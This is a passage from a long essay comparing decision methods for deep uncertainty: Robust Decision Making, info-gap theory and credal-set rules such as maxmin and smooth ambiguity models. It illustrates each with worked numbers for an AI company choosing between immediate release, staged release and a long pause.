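No action and the subsidy alone consistently did worse than the tax alone and the combined policy, so the choice was between the last two. Scenario discovery algorithms did not exist yet, so Robalino and Lempert used a statistical method to find the five inputs most closely related to emissions. Four concerned the spread of technology: how quickly costs fall with use, how quickly agents learn from one another, how much they dislike risk, and how they weigh price against performance. The fifth was the damage from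 climate change. The combined policy had lower and less variable regret than the tax alone, except where technologies spread fairly easily or climate damage was small.

Robalino and Lempert then mapped which policy was better at different probabilities of high climate damage and of a "nonclassical" world, in which the spread of technology depends heavily on learning and falling costs. The combined policy was better when both probabilities were moderate or large. This covered most of the map, partly because the combined policy did much better than the tax alone where it was the better policy and only slightly worse elsewhere.

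Someone who maximises expected value could also use this map by finding the point that matches their own probabilities. The 24.4% threshold between release and staged release serves the same purpose. RDM adds the search that reduced 30 uncertain inputs to two questions, and a way for people who disagree about both to see that they would still choose the same policy.

As a last test, Robalino and Lempert used an algorithm to search for a plausible future that would overturn their conclusion, changing inputs they had previously held constant. Lempert recalls in his chapter for Mearns and colleagues that the algorithm ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none.

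### What counts as good enough

Lempert and colleagues define a robust strategy as one with small regret over a wide range of futures and value systems. They took the idea partly from minimax regret, but they also list Savage's complaints that a single improbable disaster can decide that rule's result and that members of a group can manipulate it by lying about how seriously they take each future. An RDM analyst therefore looks at regret across the whole set of futures, not only at the largest regret.

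Analysts sometimes divide the regret by the best value available in that future, because falling $100 short matters more when the best strategy earns $200 than when it earns $1,000,000. In the three-policy example, staged release has its largest absolute regret, 20 points, if alignment is easy. Its largest relative regret is 21%, if alignment is hard, because it falls 15 points short of the best policy's 70.

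Neither version of regret settles how small is small enough. Mogensen and Thorstad found no rule for this in the RDM literature and presume that users set their own threshold. The choice matters a great deal, as a precise statement of robust satisficing shows. Let t be the lowest value that the decision-maker accepts. Then:

robustness of an option = number of states in which its value is at least t

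The rule is to choose the option with the highest robustness. In a large simulation, the analyst would use the share of futures instead of the number of states. For the three policies, the count changes with t as follows:

| Lowest acceptable value | Release | Staged release | Long pause | Most robust |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Staged release and long pause |
| 50 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Staged release |
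| 55 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Release and staged release |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Release |
| 70 | 1 | 1 | 1 | All three |
| 90 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Release |

Raising the minimum acceptable score from 50 points to 60 changes the strategist's choice from staged release to immediate release, which has the worst possible outcome, 0 points if alignment is hard. Using regret instead leaves the same problem. If the strategist tolerates a regret of up to 20, staged release is acceptable in all three states. If the limit is 10, staged release is acceptable in only one state and immediate release in two.

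Lempert and colleagues also allow an analyst to test a plan against many probability distributions instead of many states. Suppose the strategist wants an expected value of at least 60 and has no idea how probable hard alignment is, but keeps the 7:2 split between the other two states. Staged release meets the standard for any probability up to 73%, and release only up to 34%. So with the same threshold of 60, counting states favours release, while measuring the range of probabilities favours staged release. If the strategist demands 75, staged release never qualifies, and release does so up to a probability of 18%. (Both ways of counting may also conceal a judgement about which states or probabilities are likely.)

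In some fields, the threshold comes from outside the analysis. A water company may have a legal duty to supply water with a certain reliability, and an investor may require a minimum return. There is no agreed standard for how well the development of advanced AI must turn out, so a strategist using robust satisficing there should at least report the result for several thresholds, as in the table.

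RDM's founders make fairly modest claims for the method. In a 2006 paper that Mogensen and Thorstad quote, Lempert and colleagues accept that analysts should look for the optimal strategy when risks are well defined, and say that robustness "may be preferable" when uncertainty is deep. They add that RDM "does not determine the best strategy" but reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider. In his 2025 chapter, Lempert likewise writes that no single definition of robustness is best in all circumstances, and he treats choosing a definition as part of setting up the problem.

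Lempert and colleagues do not recommend robustness to everyone either. They give the example of entrepreneurs who will risk a great deal to become very rich, and who care more about the few futures with huge gains than about the many in which they merely get by. An AI company is similar if its leaders would count anything short of winning the race as failure. In effect they have set t at 90, which only release can reach.

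### When the simulation is wrong

All 1,611 futures in the climate study came from a single model. If technologies spread in a way the model leaves out, all the futures share the mistake, and so does the search for counterexamples. A critic can therefore argue that RDM results are only as reliable as the simulation behind them.

Lempert and colleagues reply that the critic is judging the model as a forecast, which has to give one accurate picture of the future. An RDM analyst instead needs a set of futures that includes at least one close enough to what actually happens, because a plan that does well in all of them will do well in that one. On this view, the main danger is a set that is too narrow. They advise analysts to include doubtful futures at first and later discard any that prove both important and implausible. People who know things the model omits can propose further futures, and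 analysts can vary the model's equations as well as its inputs.

Robust Decision Making deals well with doubts about the numbers in a model. Robalino and Lempert did not need to know how fast the cost of solar power would fall, because they tried a wide range of rates. The method is weaker against doubts about the model's structure. Lempert and colleagues admit that varying equations is harder to automate than varying inputs, and an analyst can only try equations that somebody has thought of. Including doubtful futures can also lead an analyst to reject a plan for a worse one because it fails in a dozen futures that are actually impossible. Somebody has to notice those futures and remove them, and deciding what is impossible requires the kind of judgement that forecasting also requires.

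Forecasts of AI progress show both a strength and a limit of RDM. A strategist who planned around the likely outcomes of the AI Futures Project's model would have paid little attention to the research speed-up the group later estimated, because the model gave it a very low probability. An RDM analyst, who chooses futures for their variety, would have tested plans against that speed-up as long as the model could produce it at all. But the forecasters could not rule out that the model's structure was wrong, and in that case the analyst might never have found the speed-up, however many times they ran the model.

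## Info-gap theory: how wrong the best estimate can be

Info-gap analysts start from one best estimate, rather than testing a plan in thousands of varied futures as RDM analysts do. They decide what result would be good enough, then calculate how far the estimate could be from the truth before a plan might fall short of that result. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Haifa, developed the theory. Technion's *What is Info-Gap Theory?* defines an info-gap as the disparity between what people know and what they would need to know to make a reliable decision.

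### Loads on a beam

Info-gap theory has its origins in engineering, and Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness* (2020) begin with a beam supported at each end. The engineer has an estimate of the load on each metre of the beam but does not know how wrong it is. If the load is evenly spread, the beam can bear up to 8M/L² per metre, where L is its length and M is the bending moment at which it fails. Suppose a four-metre beam fails at 10,000 newton-metres. It can bear 5,000 newtons per metre, so if the estimated load is 3,000, the estimate can be wrong by 2,000 before the beam might fail. A five-metre beam of the same strength can bear only 3,200, so the same estimate can be wrong by only 200.

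An info-gap analysis has three parts. The first is a model of how the result depends on the decision and on the unknown quantity, here the formula for the beam. The second is a performance requirement, here that the beam must not fail. The third is a family of nested sets of possibilities. The smallest set contains only the best estimate, and the sets widen as the horizon of uncertainty, h, grows. The analyst does not say how large h really is, or how likely any possibility is.

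Ben-Haim defines the robustness of an option as the largest horizon at which it still meets the requirement, r, whatever the truth turns out to be within that horizon:

robustness = the largest h for which (the option's lowest value within h of the estimate) ≥ r

If an option misses the requirement even when the estimate is right, its robustness is zero.

### How much error the three policies tolerate

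The unknown quantity can be a probability. In *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior* (Ben-Haim, 2020), the decision-maker sets a minimum for expected utility and treats the probabilities used to calculate it as uncertain. The strategist choosing between release, staged release and a long pause can do the same with p, the probability that alignment is hard. The best estimate of p is 0.1, and the set at horizon h contains every probability within h of 0.1.

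Suppose the strategist requires an expected value of at least 60. As before, release meets this standard until p reaches 0.34, and staged release until p reaches 0.73. Measured from the estimate of 0.1, release tolerates an error of 0.24 and staged release an error of 0.63. The long pause is worth only 37 on the best estimate and has no robustness. Other requirements give other results:

| Required expected value | Release | Staged release | Long pause |
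|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 68.9 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 65 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 55 | 0.30 | any error | 0 |
| 35 | 0.52 | any error | 0.05 |

Robustness shrinks in every column as the requirement rises, so a strategist who demands more from a policy can tolerate less error. A strategist who demands the full 82 points that release is worth on the best estimate can tolerate none, because release would miss the requirement if p were even slightly above 0.1. Ben-Haim calls this property "zeroing" and uses it to argue against choosing options by their estimated results alone, since nobody should count on getting exactly the estimated result.

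Each point the strategist gives up adds about 0.011 to the error that release can tolerate and about 0.055, five times as much, to the error that staged release can tolerate. Staged release scores 10.5 points lower under the best estimate, but it tolerates more error than release once the strategist is willing to settle for less than 68.9.

Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, calls this kind of choice an innovation dilemma. A new option looks better than the familiar one but is much more uncertain. The better choice depends on what the decision-maker needs. If the familiar option would reliably meet that need, there is no reason to gamble on the new one. If it clearly would not, the gamble may be the only way to succeed.

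### Where the curves cross

When the requirement is 68.9, both policies still meet it if the estimate of p is too low by up to 0.144, meaning that p is as high as 0.244 instead of 0.1. Someone who maximises expected value would also switch from release to staged release at a probability of 0.244.

The two numbers match because both policies get worse as p rises. The worst probability within any horizon is therefore the highest one, and each policy's robustness depends only on the p at which its expected value falls to the requirement. If the two policies reach the requirement at the same p, they have the same expected value there. The robustness curves are the expected-value lines with the axes exchanged, since an info-gap analyst fixes the value and reads off p for each policy, instead of fixing p and reading off the value as someone maximising expected value would.

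Two strategists can therefore agree on every number in the table, and on the estimate of 0.1, and still choose differently. One who maximises expected value chooses release, while one who needs 60 points chooses staged release. If the second needed 75 points, both would choose release. Ben-Haim accepts that choosing the best estimated outcome is a special case of satisficing, in which the decision-maker considers only the predicted optimum adequate.

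The requirement thus has as much influence in info-gap theory as the acceptable minimum has in Robust Decision Making. When a strategist has several requirements, Ben-Haim suggests that an option's overall robustness should be that of its most vulnerable requirement. If the strategist also required the probability of catastrophe to be at most 0.2, release would tolerate an error of only 0.1, because it ends in catastrophe whenever alignment is hard.

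### Room for good surprises

An estimate can also be too pessimistic. The opportuneness function measures how wrong it would have to be before a much better result, w, became possible:

opportuneness = the smallest h for which (the option's highest value within h of the estimate) ≥ w

Suppose the strategist would regard an expected value of 85 as a windfall. The smaller the error needed to reach it, the better. Release reaches it if p is 0.067, an error of only 0.033. Staged release cannot reach it, because it is worth only 73.3 even if alignment is certainly not hard. Release is therefore more open to a favourable error in the estimate, but it is also less robust to an unfavourable one when the requirement is 60.

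Ben-Haim recommends opportuneness mainly as a supplement to robustness. It can break a tie between two equally robust options, and sometimes an analyst can give up a little robustness for a much better chance to exploit good surprises. He observes that analysts in health and technological safety concentrate on robustness.

### The case for aiming at good enough

*What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010) defends robust satisficing as a standard of rational choice. Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in the 1950s as a concession to people's limited ability to calculate. Schwartz and his co-authors argue that even someone with unlimited ability to calculate should satisfice if the information needed to work out probabilities is unavailable.

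Their main example is a seventeen-year-old choosing a college, who cares most about field biology. She could score every college on everything that matters to her and weight the scores. But her scores, her weights and her predictions of her own feelings may all be wrong, and some influences, such as whether she gets along with her roommate, can't be predicted. She could instead ask which college would still be satisfactory if she were wrong. If Brown has three relevant biologists and Swarthmore has one, Brown can lose more of them before she regrets her choice, and she can see this without estimating the probability that any professor will leave.

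A critic could suggest putting a value on robustness and maximising the total value. Schwartz and colleagues answer that this total would still depend on best estimates that could be wrong, so a decision-maker should again look for a total that is good enough and maximise its robustness. They argue that this does not lead to an endless series of corrections, as long as people are willing to judge what they do and do not know.

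They also point out that several excellent colleges may be almost equally good on her best estimate but differ greatly in how good they would be if things went wrong. This part of the case is the easiest to accept, because choosing the more robust of two equally good options does not lower expected value. The choice between release and staged release is harder, because staged release scores 10.5 points lower if the estimate is right.

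Ben-Haim has a further argument, that the more robust option is often also the one more likely to succeed. Suppose the strategist now doubts the estimated values of the policies, and gives release an error of 20 points and staged release an error of 10, as in the example of the optimizer's curse. Measured in units of its own error, each policy's robustness is:

robustness = (estimated value − requirement) / error

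With a requirement of 60, this is 1.10 for release and 1.15 for staged release. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of being worth at least 60 is 86% for release and 87% for staged release. Ben-Haim proves that the more robust option also has the better chance under many other distributions, and the strategist does not need to know which of them is correct. But the proof holds only if the errors of both options have the same shape, centre on the estimates and are on the right scale, so a strategist who relies on it must already know a good deal about the errors.

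Ben-Haim also cites animal foraging as support. An animal deciding whether to leave a feeding ground needs enough energy to survive and gains less from any surplus, and a preliminary survey of 34 studies suggested that many kinds of animal choose robustly in this sense. Animals that bet badly should die out, so he takes this as a sign that robust satisficing is a good bet. But foraging animals get constant feedback on their estimates, while the strategist gets almost none, so the animals' success is weak evidence for using the method on AI policy.

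### What lies beyond the first failure

Moshe Sniedovich, the best-known critic of info-gap theory, argues in *Fooled by Local Robustness* (*Risk Analysis*, 2012) that info-gap robustness is a "radius of stability", an established measure of how much one can disturb a system before it might break down. Engineers use it for small disturbances around a value they know well, but Ben-Haim offers it for severe uncertainty, in which the range of possibilities is vast, the estimate is poor and nobody can say which possibilities are likelier. Sniedovich calls the measure "utterly unsuitable" for those conditions because it describes only the neighbourhood of the estimate.

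The three policies illustrate the problem if the best estimate of p is 0.8 instead of 0.1. The long pause is then worth 62.7 and staged release 58.7. If the requirement is 56, the pause gets worse as p falls and misses it below 0.618, while staged release gets worse as p rises and misses it above 0.945.

| Policy | Meets the requirement for | Robustness from p = 0.8 | Lowest expected value at any p |
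|---|---|---:|---:|
| Staged release | p from 0 to 0.945 | 0.145 | 55.0 |
| Long pause | p from 0.618 to 1 | 0.182 | 33.3 |

An info-gap analyst would recommend the pause, because its nearest failure is further from the estimate of 0.8. But staged release meets the requirement over about 95% of the range of p and never misses it by more than one point. The pause meets it over only 38% of the range and can miss it by almost 23 points. The pause may well be the better choice if 0.8 is a good estimate, but if it is a guess, the strategist has little reason to care that the pause's failures start slightly further from 0.8.

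This example also counts against two claims made in the theory's defence. Schwartz and colleagues describe robust satisficing as choosing the option that is good enough under the widest range of possible futures. Staged release fits that description, but the info-gap formula ranks the pause first because it measures only the distance from the best estimate to the nearest failure, not what happens beyond it. Ben-Haim also states that when only one number is uncertain, the more robust option is at least as likely to succeed, whatever the formula for its value. But if every value of p were equally likely, the pause would have a 38% chance of succeeding and staged release a 95% chance. His claim holds when all the options fail as p moves in the same direction, which is true of release and staged release.

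Sniedovich also argues that info-gap theory is a form of maximin, which Ben-Haim disputes. Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, insists that the connection can be proved. One way to see this is to give each case within a horizon h a score of h if the option meets the requirement and zero if it does not. The worst score within the horizon is then h if the option never fails there, and zero if it fails anywhere. The option's robustness is the horizon with the highest worst score.

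Ben-Haim replies that maximin suits people who know how large the error could be, while info-gap theory suits people who know what result is acceptable. Both sides are right about the mathematics. With the original estimate of 0.1 and a known maximum error of 0.2, release is worth at least 63.8 and staged release at least 67.8, so a follower of maximin chooses staged release. With a maximum error of 0.1, the worst values are 72.9 and 69.7, so they choose release. The choice changes at a maximum error of 0.144, where the robustness curves cross. Whether users of info-gap theory consider values far enough from the estimate matters much more than whether the theory deserves a separate name.

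Ecologists have used info-gap theory to choose conservation plans for endangered species. Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013) reviewed this work in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (*Methods in Ecology and Evolution*) and advised against using the theory by default. Like Sniedovich, they object that the analysis is local and sensitive to the initial estimate. They add that the choice of scale for the errors is arbitrary. In the example with errors of 20 and 10 points, raising the error of staged release from 10 to 12 lowers its robustness from 1.15 to 0.96, which makes release the more robust policy. Hayes and colleagues also found that ecologists applied the theory almost exclusively to uncertain parameters and typically ignored doubts about the model's structure, which could be just as severe.

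### Ben-Haim's reply and a proposed repair

Ben-Haim replied in the same issue of *Risk Analysis* that Sniedovich's criticism "misses the point". He argued that an analyst has to start from some model, and that it is useful to know how much error a plan can tolerate even when nobody knows how large the error is. The analyst should trust a plan only near the estimate if its robustness is small, but can trust it over a wide range if its robustness is large, so in Ben-Haim's view the theory is not merely local. He leaves it to the analyst to judge what counts as large.

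This is a good answer when robustness covers most of what could happen. With the original estimate of 0.1 and a requirement of 55, staged release succeeds at every possible value of p, so it does not matter whether the estimate was a guess. The answer is less helpful for comparing tolerances of 0.182 and 0.145 around a guess of 0.8. Neither tolerance covers much of the range, and the analyst would learn more by examining all of it. Sniedovich recommends examining every possibility, or a large and representative sample, which is close to what RDM analysts do.

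Jim Hall, who has also written with Ben-Haim, tried to supply the missing assumption. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), from a series on Sniedovich's website, quotes two versions of it. Hall and Harvey wrote in 2009 that values are less likely the further they lie from the estimate. Hine and Hall assumed more cautiously in 2010 that the true value will to some extent cluster around the estimate, though the size of the cluster is unknown. Either assumption gives the analyst a reason to start at the estimate and to worry most about failures close to it.

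Accepting the repair means admitting that the theory needs some information about likelihood, though its founder had presented it as needing none. Sniedovich finds no such assumption in Ben-Haim's books and calls its introduction "a major indictment" of the theory. He also complains that Hall left the assumption out of a later paper with Lempert and others comparing info-gap theory with RDM on climate policy. Hayes and colleagues also object to such repairs. In a passage quoted in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013), they call appeals to plausibility "incompatible with the theory's core premise" and ask users to explain why the method should work in their particular case.

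Giving up that premise seems reasonable, since people rarely consider their estimate no better than any other value. But assuming only that values of p grow less likely away from the estimate may not be enough to decide between two policies. Suppose the likelihood of p follows a bell curve centred on 0.8 and cut off at 0 and 1. If the standard deviation before the cut is 0.1, the pause meets the requirement of 56 with a probability of 96% and staged release with 95%, so the pause, which is the more robust policy, is slightly more likely to succeed. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the probabilities are 64% for the pause and 92% for staged release. Both curves fit the assumption, so a strategist who assumes nothing more cannot tell which policy is more likely to succeed.

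## Decision rules that use a set of probabilities

A strategist may know too little to choose one probability that alignment is hard, but enough to rule out many. Economists have developed several decision rules for this situation, most of which use a set of probability distributions (a credal set) instead of a single one. Much of this work responds to a thought experiment in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961).

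### Ellsberg's urn

In one version of the experiment, an urn holds 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown ratio. Somebody draws a ball, and a person can choose among four bets, which pay these amounts in euros:

| Bet | Black | Red | Yellow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Black | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Red | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Red or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 |

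Many people would rather bet on black than on red, but would rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". Both times they choose the bet whose odds they know. Black wins with probability 1/3, while red could win with any probability from 0 to 2/3. "Red or yellow" wins with probability 2/3, while "black or yellow" could win with any probability from 1/3 to 1.

No single probability distribution fits both choices. An expected-value maximiser who prefers black to red must think black is more probable than red. If they also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", they must think P(red) + P(yellow) is greater than P(black) + P(yellow), and therefore that red is more probable than black. The two choices also violate Savage's axiom P2, because the bets within each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow.

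Ellsberg considered such behaviour deliberate and orderly. He thought many people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, even though they do not expect the worst.

### Judging an option by its worst distribution

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 1989, turned this caution into a formula. If C is the credal set and u measures utility, the value of an option f is:

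V(f) = the lowest value of E_P[u(f)] for any distribution P in C

The decision-maker calculates each option's expected utility under every distribution in the set, then chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Under this rule, the urn bet on black is worth 3.33 euros and the bet on red is worth nothing, since there may be no red balls. The bet on "red or yellow" is worth 6.67 euros and the bet on "black or yellow" is worth 3.33 euros. These values match the common choices.

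Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from axioms, as Savage did for expected utility, but they weaken the independence requirement. Under the usual version, mixing two options with the same third option should never change their ranking. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has a guaranteed result, because other mixtures can work as a hedge. For example, bets on red and on yellow are each worth nothing under maxmin. But somebody who flips a coin to decide between them wins with probability 1/3 whatever the ratio of red to yellow, so the coin flip is worth 3.33 euros.

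For the three policies, the result depends on the range of values the strategist allows for p, the probability that alignment is hard:

| Credal set | Release | Staged release | Long pause | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| p from 0.05 to 0.2 | 72.9 | 69.7 | 35.2 | Release |
| p from 0.05 to 0.3 | 63.8 | 67.8 | 35.2 | Staged release |
| Every distribution over the three states | 0 | 50 | 10 | Staged release |

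With every distribution in the set, the rule is the same as ordinary maximin. With only one, it is expected utility.

In the first row, release has the highest expected value at every p in the range, so the strategist does not need a special rule. In the second, the best option depends on p, and the strategist switches to staged release because the range now extends past the expected-value threshold of 0.244. The decision therefore depends on the choice of set, as it previously depended on the choice of a single probability. People may find it easier to agree that 0.3 is possible than that it is the best estimate. But they could also agree that 0.5 or 0.8 is possible, and the formula does not specify where the range should end.

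### Giving some models more weight than others

Suppose again that one model of AI training gives a 2% chance that alignment is hard and another gives 42%. If both are in the credal set, the worst case is the 42% chance, at which release has an expected value of 52.8 and staged release 65.6. Someone who follows maxmin therefore chooses staged release, even if the pessimistic model seems very unlikely to be right.

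Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, let the decision-maker weight the distributions instead:

V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])]

The decision-maker finds the option's expected utility under each distribution π, transforms each result with a function φ, and averages the transformed results using weights μ, which express how likely each distribution is to be the right one. If φ is a straight line, this is the same as averaging the distributions and maximising expected utility. If φ curves so that losses count for more than equal gains, the decision-maker is averse to ambiguity.

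A convenient choice is φ(x) = −(1/α)e^(−αx), where a larger α means more aversion. With credences of 0.8 in the optimistic model and 0.2 in the pessimistic one, the strategist would consider each policy as good as a guaranteed score of:

| α | Release | Staged release |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 (no aversion) | 82.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.05 | 75.1 | 71.3 |
| 0.1 | 67.9 | 71.0 |
| Unlimited | 52.8 | 65.6 |

The last row is the maxmin result. The choice changes at an α of about 0.076.

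Klibanoff and colleagues think the main advantage of their model is that it separates beliefs from attitudes. If two strategists use maxmin and one has the wider credal set, an observer cannot tell whether that strategist knows less or is more cautious. In the smooth model, μ describes the belief and φ the caution. The drawback is that the strategist has to supply an exact credence for each model, which is a problem for anyone who adopted a credal set because they could not justify such numbers.

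*A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (Van Oosten and Wang, October 2026) proposes building the credal set from credences and a separate measure of caution. In the example, suppose the strategist is cautious enough to allow up to twice the original weight of 0.2 on the pessimistic model. The values of p then run from 0.02 to 0.18, and release is the better policy even in the worst case. If the strategist allows up to four times the weight, the range extends to 0.34, and staged release is better. The strategist can update the credences by Bayes' rule, and under certain conditions the set shrinks as evidence accumulates. The method answers the complaint that the limits of the set are arbitrary, but only for people who can state their credences and degree of caution.

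### When every model on the list may be wrong

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent start from one reference model, q, and assume that it is only an approximation. Their multiplier preferences use the formula:

V(f) = the lowest value of {E_p[u(f)] + λR(p‖q)} for any distribution p

One can imagine an opponent who chooses the probabilities to make an option look as bad as possible, but incurs a penalty for moving away from the reference model. R(p‖q) is the relative entropy, the sum over all states of p × log(p/q). It is zero when p and q are the same and grows as they move apart. A small λ makes the penalty small, so it represents a strong fear that the model is wrong.

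With the strategist's best estimates of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 as the reference model and λ set to 100, the opponent's best move against release is to raise the probability of hard alignment from 10% to 21%. This lowers the expected value of release from 82 to 69.2, and adding the penalty of 6.9 gives a total of 76.1. Staged release has similar values in all three states, so the opponent can do little harm to it. Its total is 70.6, which leaves release ahead. When λ is 50, staged release is ahead, with a total of 69.7 against 68.3 for release.

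The minimum simplifies to −λ × log(sum of q × e^(−u/λ)). Maximising expected utility under q, with utility measured as −e^(−u/λ), would rank the policies in the same order. With a single reference model, therefore, nobody could tell from the strategist's choices among these policies whether they feared a wrong model or simply disliked bad outcomes more.

*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to several reference models. It distinguishes ambiguity about which of the listed models is right from the fear that none of them is. The listed models, such as rival climate models, have scientific reasons behind them, while the other distributions have none and serve only as a "protective belt". Under the paper's main rule, the decision-maker calculates the Hansen–Sargent value for each listed model and keeps the lowest. With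 an unlimited λ, this is ordinary maxmin, which the paper describes as neutral towards misspecification.

The three policies show why the distinction can matter:

| What the strategist worries about | Release | Staged release |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing (p = 0.1) | 82.0 | 71.5 |
| Which model is right (p from 0.05 to 0.2) | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| Whether the model is wrong (p = 0.1, λ = 100) | 76.1 | 70.6 |
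| Both (p from 0.05 to 0.2, λ = 100) | 64.2 | 68.8 |

The two worries change the choice only when combined. In the last row, the strategist chooses staged release even though release has the higher expected value under every listed model.

This protection has two limits. First, the strategist has to choose λ, and there is no obvious way to decide between 50 and 100. Second, because the penalty uses relative entropy, it is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to a state with zero probability under every listed model. The rule therefore guards against wrong probabilities for known states, but not against states that all the models omit. Economists already apply related methods to climate policy. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, counts robust-control approaches to ambiguity among the recent advances in models that combine climate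 and the economy.

### Plans that come apart midway

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd. This behaviour appears when information arrives partway through a plan, as it does between the steps of a staged release.

Suppose a person holds a ticket that pays 10 euros if the ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn is yellow. If it is not yellow, the person will be told so and can then bet on black or red for the same prize. Planning to bet on red amounts to betting on "red or yellow", which is worth 6.67 euros under maxmin. Planning to bet on black amounts to betting on "black or yellow", which is worth 3.33 euros, so the person plans to bet on red.

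Then they hear that the ball is not yellow, and they update every distribution in the credal set by Bayes' rule. If the urn has no red balls, the ball must be black. If it has 80, the probability of black is 1/3. Black is therefore worth at least 3.33 euros, but red may be worth nothing, so the person switches to black and abandons the plan they preferred, even though they knew the announcement might come.

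Someone who does not foresee the switch could pay a small fee to keep the choice open and end up with "black or yellow", which they could have had without the fee. Someone who does foresee it would prefer not to hear the announcement, and would pay up to 3.33 euros, a third of the prize, to bet on "red or yellow" without hearing it. Someone who maximises expected value has no reason to pay to avoid information in a case like this, since they can ignore it.

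One reply is to restrict the credal set. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed that these reversals disappear if the set is rectangular. In a rectangular set, one can combine the probability of an announcement from any distribution with the updated probabilities from any other, and the result is also in the set. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that the set for the urn is not rectangular. If 80 balls are yellow, the probability of "not yellow" is 1/3. If 80 are red, the probability of black after that announcement is also 1/3. Combining the two makes the probability of black 1/9, although everyone knows that 40 of the 120 balls are black.

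One could add the missing combinations to the set. "Red or yellow" would then be worth nothing at the start and "black or yellow" 3.33 euros, so the person would plan to bet on black and never change their mind. But to become consistent in this way, they would have to discard the one solid fact they had about the urn. Rectangular sets work better where the evidence actually comes in separate steps, with independent doubts about each.

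Another reply is to plan ahead and stick to the plan. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff propose that, after the announcement, people should drop the distributions that would make them abandon the plan. In the urn, these are the distributions with fewer than 20 red balls. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that this makes people's beliefs depend on money they have already spent. If the yellow ticket costs 3 euros, the person buys it and later bets on red, but if it costs 4, they don't buy it and bet on black. In both cases they have heard the same announcement and face the same two bets, and the ticket can no longer win.

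A company can keep to a plan without adjusting its beliefs in this way. It could publish in advance which test results would stop a staged release, and make that commitment hard to reverse. This prevents the switch, but the company may then have to act against its later judgement.

A defender of maxmin can also reject the demand for consistency. At the start, the yellow ticket protects a bet on red, because the person knows that red and yellow together make up 80 balls. The announcement removes this protection, so it seems reasonable to like the bet on red less. This reasonably explains why the person switches, but someone who knows that they will switch still has a reason to pay to avoid hearing the announcement.

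These problems seem manageable for a strategist who makes a few large decisions and can commit to them publicly. They are more serious for an AI agent that updates constantly. Designers of such agents have used rectangular sets (in robust Markov decision processes) and updating that takes the original plan into account (in infra-Bayesianism).

### Whether people should avoid ambiguity

Many people avoid ambiguity, but that does not show they are right to. Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe an experiment by Yoram Halevy in which about 80% of the subjects were averse to ambiguity. These subjects tended to be the ones who failed to combine probabilities the way a Bayesian does when averaging the two models of AI training. Of the subjects who could do this with known odds, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of those who could not were averse to it.

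Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people bring to the laboratory a suspicion that is sensible outside it, where a stranger who offers a bet often knows more about the odds or can change them. Nobody is manipulating the urn in the laboratory, so on this account ambiguity aversion there is an understandable mistake, and economists should not build it into a theory of rational choice, just as they should not revise arithmetic to fit people's errors.

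Halevy's result weakens the appeal to common behaviour but does not refute the case for a credal set. His subjects combined probabilities they had been given, whereas nobody can give the strategist credences for the two models. Gilboa and Schmeidler's original explanation was that people have too little information to form a single prior, and being good at arithmetic does not give them that information. Klibanoff and colleagues say it is debatable whether breaking P2 is rational, though they think many people would still break it after careful thought. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes a belief reasonable in the first place.

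The explanation from suspicion helps separate two of the strategist's uncertainties. A rival company can watch what the strategist does and respond in the way that hurts most, so planning for its worst response may be good strategy even if the strategist has no special attitude to ambiguity. The difficulty of alignment does not respond to the strategist's choice in this way, so planning for the worst value of p needs a different justification, such as evidence too weak to rule that value out.

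## Does robustness rely on hidden probabilities?

When the strategist allows any probability of hard alignment from 0.05 to 0.3, maxmin favours staged release because of a single value, 0.3, even though release has the higher expected value over 78% of that range. Mogensen and Thorstad think it unwise to let one or two extreme distributions determine a decision, and they make the same criticism of several other rules for credal sets. The maximality rule, for example, permits any option unless some other option has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a note against the maximality rule*, applies it to someone who puts the probability that an AI pause would reduce existential risk between 0.45 and 0.65. Supporting the pause looks better at 0.65 and worse at 0.45, so the rule permits supporting it, opposing it or doing nothing,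 regardless of the values in between.

Robust satisficing seems to do better, because it considers the whole set and favours the option that is good enough over more of it. This comparison requires a way to measure parts of the set. Even the figure of 78% assumes that equal stretches of the range count equally. A measure that divides 100% among the possibilities looks very much like a probability distribution, and supporters of robust methods had said that nobody could justify one.

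### Where the counting comes from

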